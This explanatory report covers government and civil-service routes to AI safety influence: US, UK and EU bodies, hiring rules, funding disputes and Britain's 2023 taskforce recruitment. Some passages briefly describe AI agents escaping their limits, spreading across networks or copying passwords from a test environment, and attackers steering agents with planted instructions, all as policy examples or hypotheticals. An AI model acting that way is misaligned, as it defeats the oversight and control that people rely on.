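# Government advisory and civil-service roles as a route to influence on AI safety

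## Kinds of government role and the ways they influence AI policy

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, either through misuse or by acting in ways their developers did not intend. Most of this work happens in companies, universities and non-profits. A smaller group pursues it through government, as White House staff, civil servants, testers of AI models, legislative aides or outside advisers. Since 2023 they have helped write an American executive order (a president's written instructions to federal agencies, which a later president can revoke alone), build testing institutes in the United States and Britain, and draft a European code for AI companies. Some of those results have survived, but others ended when the government changed.

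Much of their attention goes to frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. A handful of companies build these models and usually know more about them than officials do.

### The main bodies

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) advises the president on science and technology but cannot make law. *The US AI policy landscape*, a guide by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, describes its power as informal, with White House staff steering agencies towards the president's priorities and brokering compromises among them.

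The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, develops measurement methods and technical standards. It houses the federal government's AI testing unit, which was called the US AI Safety Institute from 2023, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) from June 2025, and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since autumn 2026. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. This report calls the unit "the US centre" throughout. Safety is only part of its work. Its duties include making voluntary agreements with developers, evaluating models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.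 The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

That counterpart, UK AISI, grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce of 2023. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, when a minister told the UK Parliament that "AI Security Institute" better reflected the team's remit. In July 2026 the prime minister moved responsibility for it to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government, as part of a reorganisation described in that department's *Machinery of Government changes*. The institute says its mission is to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, and it also develops and tests mitigations.

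The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has legal authority to supervise how companies that provide general-purpose models meet their duties under the EU AI Act.

### Five kinds of role

A political appointee is an official chosen by the elected leadership to serve its programme, and normally leaves with it. A career civil servant is hired on merit, serves successive governments and must be impartial, which means serving any party equally well regardless of personal views. A temporary expert is a specialist who works in government for a fixed period, on a term contract, a fellowship or a secondment (a loan from another employer). A legislative aide works for a member or committee of a legislature. An independent adviser advises a government or drafts documents for it without joining its staff.

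| Role | Who appoints | Who can dismiss | What the person may say in public | Usual length of the post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political appointee | A president, a minister or someone acting for them; the US Senate confirms the top posts | The same leadership, at will | The government's line; open dissent usually ends the job | Until the government changes, often less |
| Career civil servant | A department or agency, on merit | The employer, normally for cause and by a set procedure | Facts and existing policy; no party campaigning in the official role | Open-ended, across governments |
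| Temporary expert | An agency, sometimes together with a home employer or fellowship programme | The agency; a home employer can also recall a secondee | Much the same as a civil servant while in post | From some months to about four years |
| Legislative aide | A legislator or the leader of a committee | The same person, often at short notice | Little in the aide's own name; the legislator speaks | As long as the legislator keeps the seat or committee post, often less |
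| Independent adviser | A minister, an agency or the European Commission, by invitation | Whoever issued the invitation, who may also just ignore the advice | Most things, apart from confidential material | One report, committee term or drafting round |

These patterns are typical, but contracts differ. Where a person works is a poor guide to the kind of role they hold. 80,000 Hours estimates that only about a tenth of the roughly 2,000 staff in the president's executive office are political appointees. The rest are career officials, though the White House expects everyone there to advance the administration's policies. Some people also hold two posts at once. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announces Leung's appointment as both vice-chair of the testing institute and security adviser to the government's new AI Taskforce.

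### The levers

Drafting is the least visible way to influence policy and probably the most underrated. Whoever writes the first version of a text settles questions that later readers may not notice were open. In October 2026 the US centre, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents during AI training and testing. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that their definition of a control incident depends on the word "uninstructed". The definition covers an AI agent (a system that carries out long tasks with little supervision) that breaks out of its limits on its own initiative. If an attacker tricks the agent into the same behaviour with a planted instruction, the drafters treat the action as instructed, and it does not count as the primary cause of a control incident. A company following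 the practices would classify its incidents this way, and a legislature in need of wording might copy the definition. Outsiders can also contribute to drafting when an agency asks for comments, as NIST did on 24 November 2026 with *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" is the extra ability that a person gains from an AI system.

Technical judgement matters because the people who decide policy are rarely specialists. 80,000 Hours' *Working in US AI policy* (2019) argues that elected officials are necessarily generalists who rely on specialists for their priorities and strategy as well as for carrying policy out. Specialists can sometimes reach the head of government directly. For example, UK AISI addressed a letter dated 29 November 2026 to Prime Minister Andy Burnham, and his office published it the next day. But officials don't have to follow advice, and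 an expert whom nobody consults has no influence by this route.

Testing gives a government information it would otherwise have to get from the companies. Pre-deployment testing examines a model's dangerous capabilities and safeguards before its public release. When the US centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, it had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently provide versions with the safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see the model's underlying capabilities. The developer decides how to respond to the results, since the agreements support only "voluntary product improvements".

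A government can also convene companies, which often takes little more than an invitation. NIST's AI consortium, a forum on measurement and standards, started in 2024 with about 200 industry partners and grew to about 280 members, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. The White House convenes companies at a higher level. In September 2026 the leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls and outside auditors, and by early December their representatives were meeting officials about the next steps. Under the proposed dates reported in iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci* (2026), internal teams and external auditors would be in place by the end of the year, and an independent oversight committee would first meet by 31 January 2027. Officials can ask companies about their progress toward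 these dates, but the companies are not obliged to meet them.

Hiring influences policy more slowly. An official who can distinguish skilled machine-learning researchers from people who merely sound knowledgeable can recruit good staff, who may stay after the official has left. The US centre, CAISI, has sought people through ordinary federal hiring, guest-researcher arrangements and collaborations with non-profits, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. The legal route affects a recruit's pay, how soon they can start and how long they can stay.

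Government staff also influence policy by implementing what others have decided. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* says that getting details right and drafting language that holds up is often a bigger bottleneck than finding good ideas. With export controls, for example, a president may want to keep advanced chips from a rival, but staff at the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security specify which chips and destinations the controls cover.

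80,000 Hours once estimated this sort of influence by dividing the federal government's discretionary budget by the number of people at each level. It arrived at $425 million a year for each of about 4,000 political appointees, though the $1.2 trillion budget it starts from would give $300 million. 80,000 Hours itself warns that the method counts the same money several times. The figures are less useful than the ranking, which shows that senior people direct far more money than junior ones. The method also misses much of what matters in AI policy, such as negotiated agreements, which cost hardly anything.

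### How a clause becomes a duty

A hypothetical case shows these ways of influencing policy in sequence. A government tester finds that an AI agent copied passwords out of its test environment, and that the developer told nobody for eleven days.

1. The tester writes in a memo: "Developers should tell the government promptly about such events." The tester can change the clause here by leaving the recommendation out, or by putting a number where "promptly" stands.
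2. The head of the testing unit turns the memo into voluntary guidance: "Developers should report serious incidents within 72 hours." The unit head can shelve it, and decides what "serious" covers.
3. A legislative aide copies the sentence into a bill and replaces "should" with "must". The aide also picks the definition of "developer". If it reaches only companies above a certain spending level, the others have no duty.
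4. Committee staff bargain over the bill. They might accept 15 days in place of 72 hours in exchange for keeping near misses in the text.
5. The legislature passes the bill, and civil servants write the detailed rule. They choose when the clock starts: when an engineer first sees the odd log entry, or when the company's lawyers conclude that an incident took place. A political appointee above them can delay the rule or send it back.
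6. The duty now binds. An enforcement officer receives the first late report and decides whether to warn the company, seek a fine or let it go.

The public mostly sees the vote, but a fairly junior civil servant may decide when the countdown starts, and that could matter more to a company than the number of days. None of these people could have taken the clause through every step alone.

### Timing and trust

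A drafted clause can also go unused for years. The political scientist John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) gives the standard explanation, which is that problems, proposals and politics run as separate streams. Specialists refine proposals whether or not anybody wants them, while crises and elections follow their own timetable. When the streams occasionally meet, a policy window opens, usually briefly, and whoever has a workable proposal ready can get it adopted. 80,000 Hours gives the example of the American meat-safety laws of 1906, which Congress passed four months after Upton Sinclair published *The Jungle*, his novel about the meatpacking industry. An official who wants to influence AI policy therefore needs to be in post, with a draft ready, before a crisis, because somebody else's draft may already be under consideration by the time AI becomes urgent.

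A politician with access to an expert must still decide whether to believe them. This is an example of what economists call the principal-agent problem, in which a principal, here the elected politician, delegates work to an agent who knows more, and so cannot easily tell sound advice from advice that serves the agent's own ends. An expert who fears catastrophe may overstate a test result, and one who hopes to return to an AI company may play it down. Principals respond by choosing agents who share their aims, seeking second opinions, or supervising the agents closely. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* describes a White House plan for closer supervision, under which three senior officials of the US centre would report to the director of OSTP and the National Cyber Director. However, experts under close political supervision may start to soften what they report.

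### What counts as an achievement

Officials also know more about their work than anyone trying to judge their careers. Most of the mid-level and senior federal employees whom 80,000 Hours interviewed could name a large benefit they said they had produced, in some cases savings of hundreds of millions of dollars, but 80,000 Hours could not vet their accounts.

A claim that an official influenced AI policy needs to show what changed, what would probably have happened without the official, and whether the change lasted. The change has to be in what a company or agency does or what a law requires, so a count of meetings or evaluations is not enough. What would have happened without the official can never be known for certain, but evidence can include rival drafts, a company's earlier plans, or another candidate with the same views who would have taken the post. The hardest test of durability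 is a change of government.

NIST's consortium continued through a change of administration, with a new name and a different scope. But FedScoop found that NIST had not publicly shared records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments, so an outsider cannot tell what the consortium changed.

The test is biased because any assessment based on public documents will undercount work that stops harmful policies. Federal employees told 80,000 Hours that they seldom brought about remarkably good things and more often did good by stopping policies that would have caused unintended harm, but a bad clause deleted from a draft leaves very little trace.

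### The case for and against, according to 80,000 Hours

80,000 Hours recommends government roles to people who suit them. It argues that the US government will probably shape AI regulation more than any other, because the leading AI companies and important parts of the chip supply chain fall under US law. Decision makers defer to agency employees and congressional staff, so even fairly junior people can make a big difference. Opportunities to influence policy appear and disappear quickly, and people already in government can act on them in time.

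It also describes the drawbacks. The hours are long, job security is low and turnover is high. Many roles are partisan, and a past donation to one party can shut a person out of posts under the other. Appointees have more influence than civil servants but lose their jobs when the administration leaves office. Progress from a low-level civil-service post is so slow that 80,000 Hours generally advises against starting there. That advice is about Washington; Britain has far fewer political appointees, and career officials there do more of the policy work. People who stay in government may never learn whether a policy they helped to pass did any good.

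The most serious objection is that the work can do harm, and 80,000 Hours rates the risk of accidental harm as higher than in most other AI governance careers. Officials might tie AI safety to one political camp, which would make it easier for opponents to dismiss. They might also suppress technology that would have been extremely beneficial, or give the impression that someone is managing the risks when nobody is. 80,000 Hours adds that government moves slowly, so a harmful policy is much harder to reverse than a misguided think-tank report.

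The point about reversal applies more to statutes and agency routines than to presidential decisions. By 80,000 Hours' own account, President Biden extended chip controls from particular Chinese firms to whole categories of hardware, and President Trump rolled back the broad controls in 2025. False reassurance seems to be the more persistent danger. A voter who hears that the government tests frontier models before release could easily assume that it can also block a release, but the US centre's voluntary agreements do not provide for that. 80,000 Hours advises people to rule out actions that might have a big negative impact, to get training and build a network, and to take on projects that match their abilities. This is sensible advice for avoiding blunders, but a tester can contribute to false reassurance even while doing the job well.

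## How technical experts are hired into government

The US government usually takes months to hire technical experts to test AI models or draft rules, and those who come from AI companies often take a large pay cut.

### The ordinary route

An agency first classifies the job by describing its duties, assigning it to an occupation and setting a grade, which fixes the pay range and the experience applicants must show. AI work fits this system badly. NIST's notice for a post at the US centre, *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment*, lists duties that include developing new ways to evaluate AI and running machine-learning experiments, but the basic requirements are IT-related experience and four general competencies, including customer service. Reviewers read only the first two pages of a résumé. The Institute for Law & AI interviewed practitioners for *Building AI Surge Capacity* (November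 2025) and found that hiring managers often know too little about AI to judge specialists quickly.

Pay is the next obstacle. Most white-collar federal staff are on the General Schedule, a 15-grade scale with a legal pay ceiling. The ceiling in 2026 is $197,200, according to the Office of Personnel Management (OPM)'s *Salary Table No. 2026-EX* (2026). Experienced staff can reach it before the top of the scale. In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's table for the Dallas area, *General Grade Salary Table 2026-DFW* (2026), grade 15 starts at $160,836 and reaches the ceiling at the eighth of ten steps. Some senior scientific posts pay more, up to $228,000 according to OPM's *Salary Table No. 2026-SL/ST* (2026).

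Top researchers at frontier AI companies can earn seven or eight figures a year, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Someone making $2 million would earn about a tenth as much at the General Schedule pay ceiling. The gap is much smaller for academics and non-profit researchers, and many of the people who move into government come from those backgrounds.

For the ethics review that follows, a recruit to the NIST post must complete a confidential financial disclosure form, which ethics officials compare with the duties of the job. Federal criminal law forbids officials to participate personally and substantially in a particular matter that would directly and predictably affect their own finances or those of a spouse or outside employer.

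Company shares cause the most trouble. Restricted stock units, a common form of pay at technology companies, can create a conflict of interest as soon as the company grants them, even if the employee cannot yet sell them. The usual remedies are to sell the holding, stay out of the matter, or obtain a waiver. A tester who had to stay out of every matter affecting a frontier company would have little left to do, so selling is often the only realistic choice. But if the company speeds up a grant so that the employee can sell before starting the government job, the payment may break a separate rule against outside pay for government work.

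Work on classified threats also requires a security clearance. A Secret clearance usually takes several months, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Top Secret clearance with access to the most restricted intelligence takes at least six months and often a year or more, because investigators interview relatives, neighbours and former colleagues. Only US citizens qualify, but non-citizens received 59% of the AI-related doctorates that American universities awarded in 2022. Some agencies tolerate almost no past drug use, while others discount use from several years ago. An interim clearance can save months, but some agencies restrict its holders so tightly that it is of little use.

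New staff then serve a probation period, usually one year for posts filled by open competition and up to two years for many others. During probation the agency can dismiss them with little procedure and they have few rights of appeal, which made recent recruits easy to dismiss in the cuts of early 2025. A specialist could lose the job within weeks of starting, after selling their shares and waiting a year for a clearance.

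### Quicker routes

Several legal shortcuts avoid part of this process, mainly the competition among applicants. Most of them leave the ethics and clearance rules in place.

| Route | Who pays | Who supervises | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct hire | The agency | The agency | For occupations with too few candidates or a critical need |
| Schedule A (excepted service) | The agency | The agency | From 30 days to four years, depending on the category |
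| Expert or consultant | The agency, or an outside employer if the expert waives government pay | The agency | May not do the work of regular staff or manage them |
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) assignment | The agency, the lender or both, by agreement | The agency | Two years, with one extension of up to two more; no lenders that operate for profit |
| Horizon fellowship | Horizon | The host office, agency or think tank | Up to two years |
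| TechCongress fellowship | TechCongress | The host office in Congress | Congress only |

Direct hire lets an agency skip the formal rating and ranking of applicants. NIST used it for the Frontier Assessment post. The excepted service covers jobs that agencies fill outside the normal competition, and its most useful part for hiring AI specialists is Schedule A. Under Schedule A, agencies can hire someone for 30 days to meet a critical need, with one 30-day extension, and can hire university faculty for up to 130 working days a year. OPM can add categories without asking Congress, so Schedule A is probably the easiest route to adapt.

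Under an Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) assignment, a university, non-profit or federally funded research centre lends an employee to a federal agency. The person stays on the employer's staff while the agency directs the work. They must have worked for that employer for at least 90 days, and they can lead a project but cannot conduct a federal employee's annual appraisal. The split of the salary is negotiable, so the employer can pay all of it, including with money from a foundation. Companies cannot lend staff this way, even if they are public benefit corporations. An assignment takes three to six months to arrange on average, and either side can end it at any time.

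"Special government employee" is a legal status that an agency can give someone it has already hired. It suits people the agency expects to work no more than 130 days in a year. They may keep an outside salary while the government also pays them. Somewhat looser conflict-of-interest rules apply to them, but it is still a crime for them to work on matters that affect their own finances.

Fellowships also recruit and train experts. The non-profit Horizon Institute for Public Service places specialists in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. Its *2026 Horizon Fellowship* (2025) mentions a community of more than 85 fellows and alumni. TechCongress places technologists with members and committees of Congress.

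### Rob Reich's leave from Stanford

Rob Reich, a political philosopher at Stanford University, became senior adviser to the US centre in spring 2024. His job included bringing in the views of non-profits, universities and other civil-society groups, according to NIST's *Robert Reich* (2024). He went on public-service leave and kept his professorship. A Stanford programme called Scholars in Service helped make the leave possible, according to Stanford Impact Labs' *Stanford's Rob Reich to Serve as Senior Advisor* (2024).

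Neither Stanford nor NIST named the hiring authority in these announcements or said how they divided Reich's salary. Stanford can lend staff under the IPA, and Reich, who had worked there for 25 years, met the 90-day employment requirement. Under the general rules, an IPA assignment could have lasted two years, with an extension to four, and Stanford could have paid all, part or none of his salary. The centre would have directed his work regardless of who paid him. Because he remained a Stanford employee, the conflict rules would have barred him from taking part in, for example, a decision on a federal grant to the university. After returning, he could never represent Stanford before the government on a specific matter in which he had played a substantial part as an official, such as a particular research programme.

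A professor can accept these terms fairly easily, because professors can return to their old jobs and may have no company shares to sell. Reich told Stanford Impact Labs that he wanted to learn what levers of power government has, and that universities should bring their talents into government. The IPA offers no equivalent arrangement to an engineer at a frontier company, who would have to resign or find another route.

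### Bringing experts in during an emergency

Even expedited hiring is too slow for a crisis. The Institute for Law & AI considers cases such as a hostile group using a frontier model to speed up cyberattacks, or an AI agent escaping its limits and spreading across networks. It argues that the government would need outside specialists within days or weeks, while expedited hiring routinely takes three to six months.

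The institute argues that permanent hiring cannot supply the specialists the government would need in an emergency. Keeping hundreds of them on competitive salaries would cost too much and would probably exceed the legal pay limits. Their knowledge would soon be outdated, since the people who know most about the newest systems are generally those who build them. The government also cannot predict which skills a crisis will require, and an administration that was cutting the federal workforce in 2025 was unlikely to recruit on this scale. The argument applies only to emergencies. The institute calls permanent capacity important and wants more research on how to hire people who prevent such crises.

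Its most ambitious proposal is a national AI reserve corps, modelled partly on the military reserves. The government would recruit specialists from companies, universities and non-profits, clear them in advance and leave them in their normal jobs until it needed them. When called up, they would serve as special government employees for up to 130 days a year. They might earn ordinary federal rates or a higher rate set by Congress, and employers could top up their pay. Reservists would train together, perhaps twice a year, because former officials warned that civilian reserves are prone to confusion over who is in charge.

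The institute does not settle which part of government should host the corps. The White House has prestige, but its programmes are vulnerable to a change of administration. NIST has relevant expertise but little experience of crises. The Department of Homeland Security has run emergency staffing schemes, but several researchers at frontier companies said its reputation would discourage them from joining.

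Other proposals are smaller: 

- Agencies would list the AI security experts they already employ.
- They would sign contracts in advance, so that an order for specialists took weeks instead of the several months that a new contract needs.
- Congress would create a hiring authority for AI emergencies or let companies lend staff under the IPA.
- Agencies would speed up clearances and train recruiters to assess AI skills.

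The reserve corps seems the best of these options for speed, because the slow steps happen before the crisis. It does less about conflicts of interest. If a company's model caused the emergency, the company's engineers might understand the model best, but they would have reason to play down its faults. The institute suggests barriers to keep such staff away from sensitive decisions, and acknowledges that a company might join the response partly to limit damage to its reputation. An employer could also refuse to release its best people when it needed them itself. The government would still need enough permanent experts to check what the reservists told it.

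### The dispute over outside money

A foundation that pays an official's salary may also gain influence over policy. Politico made this argument public in October 2023 with *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. The article was about Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), a grant-maker funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The grant-maker is closely aligned with effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that gives unusual weight to catastrophic risks from AI.

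Politico found that Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for what became Horizon's first group of fellows. More than a dozen AI fellows worked in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Three senators leading on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licensing companies that develop advanced AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic.

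The critics inferred from these ties that the fellows would focus Congress on distant catastrophes and steer it towards rules that suited the leading companies. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement a conflict of interest and said fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has specific policy interests. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that licensing would entrench a few large companies. But Politico did not show that a fellow had written a licensing clause for a donor. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow worked on licensing, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had publicly opposed licensing.

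Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the programme pursued no policy goals, did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks and did not direct fellows to particular offices. However, an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 stated that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the funder's interest in catastrophic risks, but also that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, said the funder played no active part in screening or placing fellows and rejected the claim of a financial motive. The office of Senator Martin Heinrich said its fellow always worked under senior staff.

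Horizon listed its fellows on its own website, so Lazzaro (2023) went too far in describing the influence as covert when summarising the story for *Fortune*. A stronger criticism is that the intermediary made the original source of the money less obvious. David Skaggs, a former chair of the Office of Congressional Ethics board, made this criticism and called for full disclosure.

The second controversy came from documents released under the Freedom of Information Act. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (April 2026) reported that Jason Matheny, a senior official in the Biden White House from March 2021 to June 2022, had used the IPA to bring in Ben Buchanan. Both men came from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which Matheny had founded. CSET received $97 million from Open Philanthropy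 between 2019 and 2021. Georgetown continued to pay Buchanan, and the federal government reimbursed it every month. Taxpayers therefore paid for his White House work, unlike the work of a fellow funded by a donor.

The article claims more broadly that Matheny hired staff who then pushed policies Anthropic supported, but it names only Buchanan, who helped design the limits on exports of advanced chips to China. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in early 2021, around the time Matheny and Buchanan entered government. In 2025, Anthropic sent the Trump administration a letter urging it to keep the export controls, which shows that the company agreed with the policy but not that it had asked for it. The Washington Examiner itself cautioned that links to CSET do not mean that donors dictated anyone's views, since donors often support people who already agree with them.

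Buchanan told the newspaper that he had "scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules" and answered only to President Biden and senior White House staff. He said both Biden and Trump had used the same authority to hire AI experts. The newspaper sought comment from Matheny through the RAND Corporation, the research organisation he now leads, but printed no reply. Senator Ted Cruz had complained in 2024 that AI fellows hired under the IPA might serve their organisations' funders. In 2025, Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest.

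Ethics rules depend on where a person works. Borrowed staff in executive agencies are generally subject to the same conflict-of-interest rules as federal employees, while fellows in Congress are subject to House or Senate conduct rules. In the executive branch, the criminal conflict-of-interest ban covers the finances of an official's employer, but not automatically those of a donor to that employer. Buchanan could therefore have followed every rule and still have faced the critics' main objection, that wealthy donors help decide which experts the government can hire. Disclosure would tell a senator or an agency head where a fellow's salary came from, but it would not change which candidates were available.

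## How the UK recruited frontier-lab researchers in 2023

In June 2023 Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) employed one researcher with experience of frontier AI. By the end of October it had a research team with recruits from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. British officials, like American ones, could not match company salaries, so pay does not explain how quickly they built the team.

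### Money first, then a safety mission

Rishi Sunak's government announced an initial £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023. (Foundation models are general-purpose AI models trained on very large amounts of data.) Safety was only part of the plan. According to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*, the money would go into infrastructure and public-service procurement, to give Britain "sovereign" AI capabilities and spread the use of AI through the economy. Ministers modelled the taskforce on the COVID-19 Vaccine Taskforce.

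The emphasis soon shifted towards safety. In May, Sunak surprised the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic by asking about the risks when they met in Downing Street, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). All three agreed to give his government access to new models before release. When the government named Ian Hogarth as the taskforce's chair on 18 June, it described safety research as a key focus for the coming months. In September it renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce. Hogarth therefore started with a budget that ministers had approved for a broader purpose.

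Hogarth had founded the start-up Songkick and the venture capital fund Plural, and co-wrote an annual report on AI progress. He reported to both the prime minister and the technology secretary, and the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* promised him the same "delegated authority" as the vaccine effort. But the taskforce still belonged to DSIT, and ordinary Treasury controls applied to its spending. Hogarth's direct access to Sunak presumably helped when a decision got stuck. The taskforce's director, Ollie Ilott, was a civil servant who had led the prime minister's domestic private office and knew how to get things done in Whitehall.

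### Hogarth's investments

Hogarth took the job unpaid and kept working as an investor. He owned shares in companies whose models or safety tools fell within the taskforce's work, so he and Sarah Munby, DSIT's most senior civil servant, reviewed his holdings one by one.

DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* lists four conflicting investments, in Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. He sold his shares in the first three, and also in Faculty, a British AI company that DSIT considered out of scope but later became a taskforce partner. The sale price reflected the shares' value when he became chair in June 2023, so he gained nothing from later events. He kept a holding in Stability AI but arranged to receive no personal gain from it. He also agreed to stay out of procurement decisions about companies he had an interest in, to keep government information from his outside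 contacts, and to take no part in Plural's decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies directly within the taskforce's scope.

Fixing the price went further than the usual American remedy of selling the shares, because he could not profit from decisions he made before the sale went through. The weakness was that the terms were not public. Baroness Stowell, who chaired the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, urged the government to publish the arrangements. Munby (2023) replied in October that the signed agreement was commercially sensitive and summarised the approach without naming any companies, so at that stage Parliament had to rely on her summary.

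### Who joined

The department's only researcher was Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his PhD in April 2023 to advise the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan. He and Hogarth did the first hiring. The table lists the best-known recruits up to February 2024.

| Recruit | Earlier post | Work in government |
|---|---|---|
| Yarin Gal | Head of a machine-learning group at Oxford, where he kept his professorship | Research director |
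| David Krueger | Assistant professor at Cambridge, working on deep learning and AI alignment | Helped plan the research programme before the November summit |
| Jade Leung | Led OpenAI's work on the governance of artificial general intelligence | Safety protocols and governance; chief technology officer by May 2024 |
| Rumman Chowdhury | Head of Humane Intelligence, formerly leader of an AI ethics team at Twitter | Safety infrastructure and evaluation of social harms |
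| Geoffrey Irving | Led Google DeepMind's Scalable Alignment Team, after earlier work at OpenAI and Google Brain | Research director |
| Chris Summerfield | Professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford | Research director for societal impacts |

Hogarth measured progress by adding up his researchers' years of experience in frontier AI. The total was three years in June, 50 after 11 weeks according to the Frontier AI Taskforce's first progress report (7 September 2023), and 150 according to its second (30 October 2023). The team was small. Hogarth told the Lords committee on 12 September that he had ten people with real frontier expertise, and the team had 23 technical researchers by February 2024, according to *AI Safety Institute* (Hogarth, 2024).

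Years of experience are easy to count and a reasonable guide to seniority, but the total rises with any experienced hire, however briefly they stay. The reports also do not explain how part-time academics were counted.

Partner organisations supplied skills that the small team lacked. There were 11 by the end of October:

- ARC Evals, which had tested OpenAI and Anthropic models for the ability to copy themselves and adapt without human help
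- Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models
- Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety, two non-profits working on AI safety
- Trail of Bits, a cybersecurity firm whose work for the taskforce was led by Heidy Khlaaf, who had run the safety evaluation of Codex at OpenAI
- RAND, Gryphon Scientific, Advai, Faculty and OpenMined
- The Collective Intelligence Project, whose co-founders, Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang, joined on secondment to develop social evaluations

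The AI researchers on the external advisory board were Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Paul Christiano, who had run OpenAI's language model alignment team. The security officials were Anne Keast-Butler, director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ; Matt Collins, a deputy national security adviser; and Alex van Someren, the chief scientific adviser for national security. The board also included Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges. The vice-chair was Matt Clifford, an investor who was helping Sunak prepare the summit.

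### Why they came

Hogarth told the Lords Communications and Digital Committee that his recruits could earn ten times as much by staying in the private sector (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). British departments can pay scarce specialists an allowance on top of the normal salary for their grade, but it is far too small to close that gap. Leung took a big pay cut when she left OpenAI, according to TIME's *Jade Leung*.

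The taskforce instead competed by offering researchers the chance to build the first team in any G7 government that could evaluate frontier models, just before a global summit on AI safety. Donelan and Sunak backed it publicly, so recruits had reason to think somebody in government would read their work. Researchers who did not want to leave their jobs could keep a professorship, as Gal did, or join on secondment. Leung said she joined because decisions about AI should belong to a body that represents the public.

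Researchers also needed computing power and access to the companies' models. The prime minister's data science team helped to provide computing power, and the University of Bristol was due to host Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer with thousands of specialised chips. But Isambard-AI did not yet exist, and officials were still working out what the companies meant by "early or priority access" to their models. Recruits in 2023 therefore had to trust the government to deliver much of what it offered.

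### From taskforce to institute

Sunak announced on 26 October 2023 that the taskforce would become the AI Safety Institute. A week later, in a letter to the Lords committee, Donelan described the change as a move to a more permanent structure (Donelan, 2023, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*). In May 2024, the institute reported having more than 30 technical researchers and announced an office in San Francisco (AI Safety Institute, 2024, *Our fourth progress report*). It was renamed the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, according to a note on the same page as the report.

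The institute's funding has grown under the Labour governments that followed Sunak's. It received £240 million in 2025 and has an annual budget of about £66 million, according to Mint's *AI oversight*, a September 2026 opinion column. The October 2026 Budget added another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The 2024 headcount is therefore probably well out of date.

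Several early figures have left. Krueger returned to academia and advocacy after about six months. Chowdhury was no longer a research director by February 2024, when Hogarth announced that Chowdhury and the institute would find other ways to work together, partly so that she could continue her other projects. DSIT's register listed 9 December 2025 as the end of Hogarth's term as chair. Irving, who had become chief scientist, now leads Sequent, an alignment research non-profit that started in June 2026 and hopes to raise $100 million to $150 million, according to the news digest X-Risk Daily. Leung has stayed and is now vice-chair.

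The best-documented move to a frontier company is that of Clifford, the advisory board's first vice-chair and later an AI adviser to the prime minister. He joined Anthropic in 2026 and initially planned to keep chairing ARIA, a public research funding agency. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee described his new job as global lobbying and called the combination a clear conflict of interest. ARIA also buys services from Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*. Anthropic replied that Clifford had neither taken part in nor seen ARIA's commercial talks with the company. He resigned from ARIA on 7 September, saying he did not want his new role to distract from its work, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026).

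### A narrow pool, close to the companies

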